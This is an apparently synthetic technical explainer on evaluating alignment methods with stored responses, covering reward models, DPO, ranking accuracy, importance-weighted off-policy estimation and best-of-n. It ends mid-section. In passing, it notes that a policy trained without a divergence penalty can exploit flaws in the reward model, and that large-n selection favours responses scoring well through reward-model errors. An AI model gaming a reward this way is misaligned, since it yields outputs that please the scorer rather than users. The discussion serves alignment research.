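# What offline alignment evaluations on fixed responses can and cannot show

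## How alignment methods are tested on responses that already exist

Alignment methods are techniques for making a language model's answers fit what people want, such as accuracy, safety or a match with one person's taste. The direct way to test a method is to apply it to a model, have the model answer a set of prompts, and ask people or a stand-in for them to judge the answers. A fixed-response evaluation takes fewer resources. The researcher uses the method to rank, reweight or choose among responses that already exist, then scores the outcome, without having a model write anything new during the test.

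Papers on alignment often report both kinds of result, sometimes under the same name, and the two do not answer the same question.

### Policies, preference pairs and reward models

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model is therefore a policy, written π(y | x), which gives a probability distribution over responses y for each prompt x. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is the whole response.

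A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which one a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. Developers like this format because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, but the label records only which answer the person preferred, not whether they cared about the fact, the caveat or the fuller sentence.

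A reward model turns such labels into a score. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer, and attach a new one that gives a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. They then fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and links scores to the outcomes of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

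Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that scores 2 points higher wins about 88% of the time. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes none of the predictions, and a reward of 3.1 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

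### How a reward changes what a model writes

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the language model unchanged. The system samples n responses to the prompt, scores them all, and returns the highest-scoring one. Each answer therefore requires n generations.

Reward-guided decoding steps in earlier, while the response is still under construction. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, an overview from 2026, describes it as the counterpart, at the time of use, of training on human feedback. In the version that Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, study, the system takes the k most probable next tokens and picks the token v with the highest value of

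$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda \, r(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and λ sets how much the reward counts against the model's own probabilities. The reward model therefore has to score unfinished responses, although preference pairs contain finished ones.

Training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable in small steps. The objective also contains a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage:

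$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can start producing text that exploits flaws in the reward model.

This objective has an exact solution, and the solution explains why "reweighting" comes up so often in the field:

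$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes a common alignment pipeline that fits a reward model to preferences and then reweights a fixed reference policy. The reweighting multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. A response with zero probability under the reference policy therefore still has zero probability afterwards. PPO only approximates this solution, since nobody can list and reweight every possible response.

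Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs the same formula backwards. If the optimal policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the policy: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, it equals τ log(π*/π_ref). That extra term cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared. DPO can therefore skip the reward model and train the language model directly on labelled pairs. Write h(y) for log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), the amount by which training has raised or lowered the log-probability of response y. DPO minimises

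$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, with β in the role of τ. The standard version needs no newly generated text during training.

### Three forms of the test

We return to the question about the South African president and assume, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a model can give only four answers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Stored response | Reference policy | Reward | Reweighted policy (τ = 1) | Policy after tuning |
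|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jacob Zuma." | 40% | 0 | 20% | 30% |
| "Cyril Ramaphosa." | 30% | 1 | 40% | 35% |
| "Cyril Ramaphosa, as of my last update. Please check a recent source." | 10% | 2 | 36% | 20% |
| "Yes, I do." | 20% | −1 | 4% | 15% |

The most common test uses a labelled pair of responses. Say a person preferred the cautious Ramaphosa answer over "Jacob Zuma." The reward model scores them 2 and 0, which agrees with the label. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs where the model agrees with the label, and guessing gets 50%. Some benchmarks add more wrong answers to lower the score from guessing. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses one good response and three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%.

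The same test can be applied to a reweighted policy instead of a reward model alone, by checking whether the policy ranks the pair correctly. In the table, the reweighted policy does so, giving the preferred answer 36% and the other 20%, although the reference policy favored the other answer four to one. Rezk and colleagues do something similar for reward-guided decoding. They add up the decoding score over all the tokens of each stored response and check whether the preferred response gets the higher total. They call the result policy accuracy, a name that can mislead because no policy generates any text during the measurement.

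In another design, the researcher stores several responses to each prompt, the method under test picks one, and an evaluator scores the pick. Malik and colleagues generate 16 responses per prompt with a single model, then grade each reward model as if its top choice had been the generating model's answer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, store 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts from benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check correctness. Roh, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *SQUARE*, have every method rerank the same eight stored responses to each instruction, and say that this measures the quality of reranking rather than generation.

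In a pool test, a selector scores responses to pick among them, and an evaluator grades the picks. The evaluator can be a person, a program that checks answers, or another model. Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics both assign scores to generated text, though two mostly separate research communities have built them. One reward model can easily be used in both roles, and its errors as selector then inflate the grades it gives as evaluator.

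The remaining design tests a model that has already been trained. The researcher gives the model both responses from a labelled pair and records the probability it assigns to each. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other.

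Response length complicates this measure. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to be less probable than short ones, and the second sentence of the cautious answer in the table lowers that answer's probability. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this penalty, but Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sample text from the adjusted distribution. The adjusted figure may therefore be a poor guide to the answers users get.

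Reward accuracy is a rival measure that is easy to confuse with ranking accuracy. For models trained with DPO, it counts a pair as correct if the preferred response's probability, divided by its probability under the reference policy, is higher than the same ratio for the other response. In the table, tuning raised the probability of the cautious answer from 10% to 20% and cut that of "Jacob Zuma." from 40% to 30%. This is a success on reward accuracy but a failure on ranking accuracy, because the wrong answer is still more probable. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, since users receive samples from the tuned policy and not from a ratio of two policies.

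Studies that do generate new text usually report a win rate instead, which is how often an evaluator prefers one system's response to another's on the same prompt. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) uses a typical version, the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's response gets a higher gold reward than the reference policy's. The gold reward is the score that the experiment treats as the truth, and both responses are newly generated. But a researcher can also compute a win rate from a stored pool, for instance by comparing the selected response with one drawn at random from the same pool. The calculation is the same in both cases, so a reader has to find out where the responses came from before taking a win rate as evidence about what a model would write.

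### Why researchers use stored responses

The most obvious reason to test on stored responses is that it saves money and time. Frick and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive and time-consuming" to judge a reward model by training a new language model with it and evaluating the result. PPO involves repeated rounds of sampling, scoring and updating, and every reward model under comparison requires its own run. With a stored pool, researchers generate the responses only once. Frick and colleagues' pool contains 81,760 responses, and testing another reward model on it takes one scoring pass.

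The case for using fixed responses is stronger when humans judge them, because a vote applies only to the responses the voter saw. If a new model writes a third answer, the old vote can't show how that answer would have fared, so votes are reusable only while the responses stay fixed. Frick and colleagues draw on 16,038 votes, cast by 6,120 people on queries in over 121 languages, from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Few groups could collect that many votes again for each new method. Liu and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but expensive and hard to scale.

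Fixed responses also make a test repeatable. Models usually generate text by random sampling, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When every method is tested on the same stored responses, none can score higher because of lucky samples. The choice of prompts and responses can still favour one method, but anyone can inspect that choice and rerun the test.

Probably the strongest scientific reason to use stored responses is that they separate the quality of the scorer from everything else in a training run. If a model comes out of PPO no better than before, the cause may be the reward model, but it may also be the learning rate, the strength of the penalty or the model that training started from. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that try to capture individual users' preferences, follows the same logic when it uses reward models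 downstream. It keeps the language model fixed so that differences in the results reflect the reward models. However, a test on stored responses leaves out the training run, so it can't show how a reward model behaves inside one.

### Three claims that one result may be asked to support

Suppose a new reward model ranks 80% of labelled pairs correctly, while an older one ranked 70% correctly. (These numbers are invented too.) Different authors might cite this result as evidence for any of three claims.

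The result fairly directly supports the modest claim that the new model ranks responses better, for responses like those in the test and people like those who labelled them. But "better" here means closer to a set of labels, and labelling involves discretion. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that general principles such as helpfulness often don't settle which of two responses should win, so an annotator has to decide which consideration matters more. High accuracy then partly measures agreement with those decisions.

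A stronger claim is that best-of-n selection with this reward model would give users better answers. A stored pool comes close to testing this, because best-of-n is a choice among finished responses. Labelled pairs test it less directly. The PRISM pair compares an old, weak model with a much stronger one, and a reward model that ranks such pairs correctly may still have trouble ranking sixteen attempts by one model that differ in a single step of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger n makes it easier to find a response that scores well because of the reward model's errors, so success with 4 candidates does not establish success with 400. To support the claim, the pool also has to come from the model that people will use.

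Developers mostly care about whether a model trained or steered by the method would write better text. Frick and colleagues call the performance of the language model after RLHF the "ultimate test" of a reward model. This is hard to test on stored responses because training changes which responses occur. It pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, which can include responses that were rare or absent in the stored data. Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy under the distribution that produced the training pairs does not guarantee good behaviour under the distribution that the optimised policy produces. Importance weights, which account for differences in how often two policies give the same response, can correct part of this mismatch, but only where the stored data overlap with the responses the new policy would produce.

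Some properties of a model do not appear in stored pairs. Razeghi lists how often a model asks a clarifying question instead of answering, how it trades one principle against another in its own responses, and anything in a conversation that depends on its earlier replies. These all depend on the model's own distribution over responses, which a corpus of existing candidates does not sample.

Ranking existing responses well is not sufficient for writing good ones, and it is not necessary either, at least when ranking is measured by likelihood. A tuned model might assign tiny probabilities to both responses in a labelled pair, with the worse one slightly ahead, and put nearly all of its probability on a third answer that is better than either. It would fail the likelihood check on that pair but still give users good answers.

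Rezk and colleagues say that most work on personalised alignment, which aims to fit a model to one user's preferences, implicitly assumes that better ranking leads to better behaviour. They caution that their own policy accuracy metric is limited in this respect, because a method might rank existing responses correctly but generate text quite unlike anything the user would write.

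## What reweighted responses can and cannot show in statistical theory

Off-policy evaluation is the statistical problem of estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced. For a language model, the data are prompts, stored responses and their grades. The theory gives exact conditions under which these grades can be used to estimate how well new responses would score, and explains why those conditions are so hard to meet once responses run to hundreds of tokens.

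### From stored grades to the value of a policy

Write q(x, y) for the average grade that an evaluator would give response y to prompt x. The value of a policy π is the average grade of the responses it writes itself:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, q(x,y)$$

A plain average over stored responses gives the value of the policy that wrote them, not the model under test. Razeghi draws this distinction in terms of risk, or average loss. On-policy risk is the average loss on responses that the model under test generates, and off-policy risk is the average loss on responses from a fixed corpus, with the same prompts and loss function. Off-policy risk under this definition doesn't depend on the model, so a test needs a further step, such as selection or reweighting, to bring the model in.

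Importance weighting is the standard step. Multiply and divide each term of the sum by the reference policy's probability:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, q(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, q(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the reference policy, with each grade multiplied by the importance weight w = π/π_ref. So a researcher can get the new model's value by weighting the grades of the old model's responses.

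The invented example about the South African president shows this working. Tuning moved the probabilities of the four possible answers from 40%, 30%, 10% and 20% to 30%, 35%, 20% and 15%. The middle two answers, which name Ramaphosa, get a grade of 1, and the others get 0. The reference policy's value is therefore 0.40. The two correct answers have weights of 35/30 ≈ 1.17 and 20/10 = 2, so the weighted average is 0.30 × 1.17 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.55, which equals the tuned model's probability of answering correctly.

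This calculation relies on several conditions, one of which is overlap. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) states this condition as a requirement that the reference policy give positive probability to every response the target policy might produce. If tuning had taught the model a fifth answer, the stored data would contain no example of it, and reweighting the other four could not make up for that. Ordinary sampling gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability, so overlap often holds formally. The problem in practice is usually weak overlap, where the probabilities are positive but so small that the relevant responses never appear in the stored data.

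The researcher must also know both probabilities in the ratio. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out in *OTROPE* that these probabilities are often unavailable for models behind a commercial interface. Preference datasets are also difficult because their responses may come from a mixture of models that nobody recorded in enough detail.

Finally, the grade must depend on the prompt and the response, not on the method under test. In a study of online shopping, *AliExpress Learning-To-Rank*, Huzhang, Pang and colleagues (2020) found that ranking metrics computed on logged lists could disagree badly with live sales. Customers' interest in an item depends on what appears beside it, so a customer who bought an item from the logged list may not buy it from a reordered one. A preference label has the same weakness, because it records how a response compared with one particular alternative. The method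 also shouldn't have been tuned on the grades used to evaluate it, or chance errors in those grades will count in its favour.

### Plug-in, weighted and doubly robust estimates

The plug-in estimator, also called the direct method, does not use the weights. The researcher fits a model ĝ that predicts grades, samples new responses from the target policy, and averages the predicted grades. This requires no response probabilities, but any systematic error in ĝ carries over into the estimate. The method reduces the grading needed, but it is not a fixed-response evaluation because it requires new responses.

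The weighted estimator averages w times the observed grade over the stored responses. It doesn't require a model of what makes a response good, and it is right on average whenever the conditions above hold. But its variance can be high, because a few responses with large weights can determine the result.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the plug-in estimate and uses the stored grades to correct it:

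$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat g(x_j, \tilde y_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat w_i\,\big(g_i - \hat g(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

The N responses ỹ are new ones from the target policy, and the n responses y are old ones with real grades g. If ĝ is right, the errors in the second sum average out to zero. If the weights are right, the second sum estimates the plug-in's error under the target policy and removes it. A few lines of algebra give the remaining bias when both are off:

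$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat w - w)(q - \hat g)\big]$$

The two errors multiply, so either one being zero is enough, and two modest errors leave a small bias.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapts all three estimators to preference pairs to estimate the probability that a response from the new policy beats one from the reference policy. When both stored responses come from the reference policy, the weighted estimate is half the average weight of the winning responses. If the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the estimate is 50%, as it should be.

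They tested the doubly robust version on generated film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the preferences. The true probability was 0.681. In some runs they replaced the preference model with random numbers, and in others they computed the weights from the wrong reference policy. The error became small as the sample grew if either component was correct, but hardly improved beyond 800 pairs if both were wrong. This confirms the algebra under favorable conditions, since the researchers knew the true preference function and the true reference policy. They also assume that the weights have an upper limit, and for long text the result depends heavily on that assumption.

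### What a stored pair measures

Many tests on stored pairs use no importance weights. They ask how a policy divides its probability between the two responses. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, write this quantity down for any stored set S:

$$\pi_S(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{z \in S} \pi(z \mid x)}$$

This is the target policy restricted to the stored set, as if the model could say nothing else.

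Suppose the reference policy gives each of two stored responses a probability of 0.01. After tuning, the response that people preferred has a probability of 0.03, the other still has 0.01, and the remaining 0.96 is spread over responses that nobody stored. The restricted probability of the preferred response has risen from 0.01/0.02, or 50%, to 0.03/0.04, or 75%. A paper could report this as a large improvement, even though users will see one of the two stored responses only 4% of the time and the test contains no information about the other 96%. If the preferred response has a grade of 1 and the other has a grade of 0, the tuned policy's value could be anything from 0.03, if every unstored response has a grade of 0, to 0.99, if every unstored response has a grade of 1.

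Razeghi gives a general bound on this kind of gap. The difference between on-policy and off-policy risk is at most 2 · L_max · TV, where L_max is the largest possible loss and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one set of responses. A corpus split equally between the two stored responses has a distance of 0.96 from the tuned policy, so the bound is 1.92 L_max. This bound is uninformative, because two average losses between 0 and L_max can't differ by more than L_max. Removing the factor of 2, which is unnecessary for losses in that range, still leaves a bound of 0.96 L_max. The actual gap will nevertheless be small if the unstored responses happen to be about as good as the stored ones.

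Bhargava and colleagues also derive the weighting that the plain pair test leaves out. The tuned policy would produce this pair about three times as often as the reference policy (0.03 × 0.01 against 0.01 × 0.01), so the pair should count about three times as much in the average. They multiply each set's score by ν(S)/ν₀(S), the probability of the set under the target policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data. They prove that the weighted average is unbiased for their measure of value, the chance that the first response in a policy's own list is the one people prefer. The correction works across many pairs, and the other 96% of the tuned policy's output enters the average only through other pairs that contain some of it.

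The factor equals 1, and can be dropped, when the stored set contains every possible response. That is a reasonable assumption for a fixed menu of options, and Bhargava and colleagues' test on language models has this form. They took 500 prompts with seven stored responses each, used a small model called Phi3 as the source of the data, and evaluated blends of Phi3 and Llama 3. Weighting by sets had the lowest error for lists of more than two responses, and the simplest weighting had the highest error at every list length. These results are useful evidence about which estimator to choose, but they don't show what Llama 3 would have written, because the policies could give only the seven stored responses.

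### How much improvement a small pool can reveal

A selector can't return anything better than the best stored response, so the size of the pool limits the gain that a test can show. Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and the pool holds two independent draws, A and B, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A perfect selector returns

$$\max(A,B) = \frac{A+B}{2} + \frac{|A-B|}{2}$$

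The first term averages zero, the same as a random choice. The difference A − B is normal with mean zero and standard deviation √2. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which is 2/√π here, and half of that is 1/√π, or about 0.56. So even a perfect selector gains an average of only 0.56 standard deviations over a random choice between two draws. With sixteen draws, the average gain rises to 1.77.

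Real selectors achieve less than this. If a selector picks the better of two responses 80% of the time, and is as likely to err on lopsided pairs as on close ones, the gain is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.56, or about 0.34 standard deviations. Mistakes are usually more common in close pairs, where they reduce the gain only slightly, so the true gain at 80% accuracy is probably somewhat higher.

If answers are either right or wrong and each response is correct with probability p, a perfect selector with two responses succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)², a gain of p(1 − p) over a random choice. That gain is at most 25 percentage points, and it is under one point when the model solves the problem 1% of the time.

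These ceilings matter when comparing a selection result with a training result. Training can shift the whole distribution, and an average improvement of two standard deviations would exceed any gain that a pair or even a pool of sixteen can show. A small gain on a stored pair is therefore weak evidence that a method is ineffective. It also makes little sense to compare raw gains between papers that used pools of different sizes, or between a pool from one model and a pool that mixes weak and strong models, because quality varies more in the mixed pool.

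### Why the weights fail for long text

Importance weighting appears to solve the restricted-pair problem, since it estimates the value of the unrestricted policy. For long responses it mostly doesn't work, and the reason is variance. A response's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens:

$$w(x,y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

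The weights average 1 and have variance E[w²] − 1, so the noise in the estimate depends on the second moment, E[w²]. Researchers usually report the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes as the number of samples that effectively contribute. For a large sample of n responses, it is about n/E[w²].

Suppose that the log of the ratio at each token is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the two models typically differ by about 10% in the probability of a token. Then E[w²] = e^(0.01T). For responses of 100 tokens, E[w²] is 2.7, and 10,000 stored responses carry about as much information as 3,700 responses from the target policy. At 500 tokens, E[w²] is 148, and the equivalent number is 67. At 1,000 tokens, E[w²] is about 22,000, and the 10,000 stored responses carry less information than a single response from the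 target policy.

The observed sample can hide how much the weights vary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a decision problem in which the exact variance of the weights is 2.8 after 4 steps, 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated runs was lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance is far higher. Runs with enormous weights are too rare to appear in the sample, so a researcher who uses the sample to judge its own reliability will be falsely reassured.

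*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a model answering competition mathematics problems from AIME24 with the same model after it had seen a critique of its earlier attempt. The average log ratio was 0.129 per token, a difference of roughly 14%, and about 142 over whole responses.

When such an average is taken over the target policy's own responses, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that, in a fairly general setting, a sample size of roughly e raised to that divergence is necessary and sufficient for accurate estimation. If the log ratio of 142 is treated as that divergence, accurate estimation requires more than 10^61 stored responses. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the second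 moment is always at least as large as that exponential and can be far larger. The figure of 142 depends on the setting. A critique in the prompt may change a model's answers more than light tuning would, and mathematical solutions are long (about 1,100 tokens here, going by the two averages). But a log ratio a tenth as large would still require more than a million samples.

Doubly robust estimation has the same problem, because its correction uses the same weights. In a simulation by Xiang and colleagues, weak overlap left nearly all the weights close to zero. The correction therefore had almost no effect, and the estimate relied on a grade model that they had deliberately made wrong.

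### What clipping the weights costs

The usual remedy is to clip the weights, replacing any weight above a chosen limit c with c. This reduces variance but introduces bias. For grades that are never negative, clipping lowers the expected estimate by E[max(w − c, 0) · q]. All of this loss comes from responses that the new policy made much more likely, which are often the ones alignment was meant to promote.

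In the example about the president, clipping at 1.5 cuts the cautious answer's weight from 2 to 1.5. The estimated value becomes 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50, but the true value is 0.55, so the estimate misses a third of the real improvement over 0.40. With clipping at 1, the estimate misses the entire improvement.

Other ways of limiting the weights also change what is estimated. Weighting each token separately keeps the ratios moderate, but *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that token-level weights give unbiased gradients for a different objective from the one that whole-response weights target. Some training methods instead use the geometric mean of the token ratios. *VESPO* (2026) points out that this gives the same weight to responses of different lengths if their per-token ratios are the same. If every ratio is 1.1, the true weight is 2.6 for a response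 of 10 tokens and almost 14,000 for one of 100.

Song and colleagues found that training went best when they dropped the weights altogether. This doesn't carry over to evaluation, where the estimate of a policy's value is itself the result, so any bias makes the result wrong. Training can tolerate some bias because a biased gradient can still point in a useful direction, and later steps can correct it.

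*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) shows how misleading stabilised weights can be. The study compared five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-5's judgments as ground truth. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the weighted estimates ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as chance. Plug-in estimates from newly generated responses, scored by a cheap judge calibrated against GPT-5, ordered 94% of pairs correctly on average, and adding the doubly robust correction didn't help.

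A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. If every weight were 1, the effective sample size would be 100%, but the estimate would be the value of the reference policy whatever the target was. Uniform weights can't supply responses that the stored data lack. Landesberg and Narayan found that for policies that differed meaningfully from the source, between 19% and 49% of stored responses fell in the region where the target policy puts 90% of its probability. The probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. For a clone of the source model, every weight should be 1, but the raw effective sample size was only 26%.

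Xiang and colleagues represent responses as points in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, then weight the graded responses so that they resemble the target policy's responses in that space. This method needs no probabilities, and it did better than the other estimators in their tests. It assumes that similar texts have similar grading errors, which seems less safe when one wrong digit or omitted warning separates a good answer from a bad one. It also needs new text from the target policy, though nobody has to grade that text.

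### Where weighting works

Off-policy evaluation can still work, and its weights are much more stable when they don't involve the probability of a whole text. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, ICML 2026) ranks models from human votes. People vote on only some pairs of models for each prompt, and the choice of pairs may depend on the prompt. The method predicts the missing votes, then uses the observed votes to correct the predictions, dividing each correction by the probability that someone voted on that pair. In simulations, 95% confidence intervals from the predictions alone contained the true score only 5% to 20% of the time, compared with 85% to 97% with the correction.

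This addresses missing labels but does not help with unseen responses. The ranking covers only models whose responses people have already judged, and a model with no votes has no overlap with the data. Frauen and colleagues warn that even here the estimates become unstable when some pairs are very unlikely to be labeled. They suggest trimming or clipping, which have the drawbacks described above.

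Defenders of stored data have a more direct reply, which is that alignment often changes a model only moderately, and moderate changes are measurable. Suppose no response becomes more than C times as likely as it was. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] \le C \cdot \mathbb{E}[w] = C$$

so n stored responses are worth at least about n/C. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses this inequality to show that variance grows only in proportion to the largest weight, and not to its square. With C = 3, a set of 3,000 graded responses is worth at least 1,000 from the new policy. Nor are such policies necessarily dull. If quality is normally distributed, a policy that triples the probability of the best third of responses and drops the rest gains 1.09 standard deviations, almost twice the ceiling for a stored pair.

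Some alignment methods limit how much they can raise a response's probability above its value under the reference policy. Reweighting the reference policy by e^(r/τ) can't raise it by more than a factor of e^(R/τ), where R is the range of the rewards. Best-of-n can't raise it by more than a factor of n. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, estimate the best-of-n weights without access to response probabilities.

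The reply is correct, but it covers less of ordinary training than it might seem to. The limit applies to the whole response, so for a response of 500 tokens, a factor of 3 allows each token's probability to rise by only 0.2% on average. A model that has picked up a slightly different tone will often exceed that. The usual penalty on Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't guarantee the limit, because it restrains the average log ratio and not the largest weight. Landesberg and Narayan conclude that logged responses may be enough for near-clones of the original model, short outputs, and choices from a fixed set of tools. For open-ended writing under a policy that has changed substantially, they recommend generating new responses.

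## Best-of-n replayed from stored samples

A stored pool of responses can exactly reproduce one kind of deployment, best-of-n sampling. Suppose a company plans to deploy a model with best-of-16. A researcher who samples 16 responses from that model with the same settings, and applies the same reward model, has run the company's system. The reward model can score the responses a year after they were sampled, because selecting a response doesn't change it.

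In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions while browsing the web. Their best system used best-of-n, and people preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

### The weight of a response under best-of-n

Unlike the token-by-token products that fail for long text, the importance weights for best-of-n don't depend on length at all. Let F(y) be the share of the reference policy's responses to a prompt that score no higher than y, so that F is the rank of y on a scale from 0 to 1. If no two responses tie, the rank of a randomly sampled response is uniform on that scale. The highest of n independent ranks is below u only if all n of them are, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is the density of the winner's rank, and the density for an ordinary response is 1, so the ratio of the two is

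$$w_n(y) = n\,F(y)^{\,n-1}$$

The top response has the maximum possible weight, n. Under best-of-16, a response of median rank has a weight of 0.0005.

This limit makes best-of-n a favourable case for off-policy estimation. The average squared weight is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, regardless of response length. For best-of-16, 4,000 graded responses are therefore worth about 480 sampled from the target policy.

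When a model has only a few possible answers, ties matter and the formula changes slightly. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n returns y as F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F⁻ counts only responses that score strictly lower. Applied to the invented example about the South African president, this gives:

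| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Best-of-2 | Weight for best-of-2 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I do." | −1 | 20% | 4% | 0.2 | 0% |
| "Jacob Zuma." | 0 | 40% | 32% | 0.8 | 0.03% |
| "Cyril Ramaphosa." | 1 | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 18.5% |
| The cautious Ramaphosa answer | 2 | 10% | 19% | 1.9 | 81.5% |

### How far best-of-n moves a model

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy is the average of log w over the responses that best-of-n returns. That average is log n plus (n − 1) times the average log rank of the winner, which is −1/n. So

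$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.19 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.24 for n = 512. All three are much smaller than the average log ratio of 142 in Song and colleagues' critique experiment.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers used as an exact value, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In their tests with Gemma 9B, the formula noticeably overstated the divergence by n ≈ 20 for "What is the capital of France?", a question with few plausible answers. The formula is nearly exact for open-ended text. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.0005 for n = 16 and δ of one in a million. Because any error overstates the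 divergence, plots of reward against divergence that use the formula make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

When the selector's own score decides the winner, best-of-n beats a fresh response from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because best-of-n draws n of the n + 1 samples and each is equally likely to score highest. This limit is the same whether the score is good or useless.

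### One pool for every n

Best-of-16 can be measured by repeatedly sampling 16 responses and grading the winner. A pool of 512 responses gives 32 such trials if no response is reused, but any 16 responses from the pool are an equally valid trial, and there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose them. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends a more efficient estimator than repeated trials, and *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) writes one out and credits it to Nakano and colleagues.

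The estimator averages over every subset without listing them. Sort the M stored responses from lowest to highest selector score. The response in position i wins a subset of size n if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Its share of the wins is therefore

$$\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{M}{n}}$$

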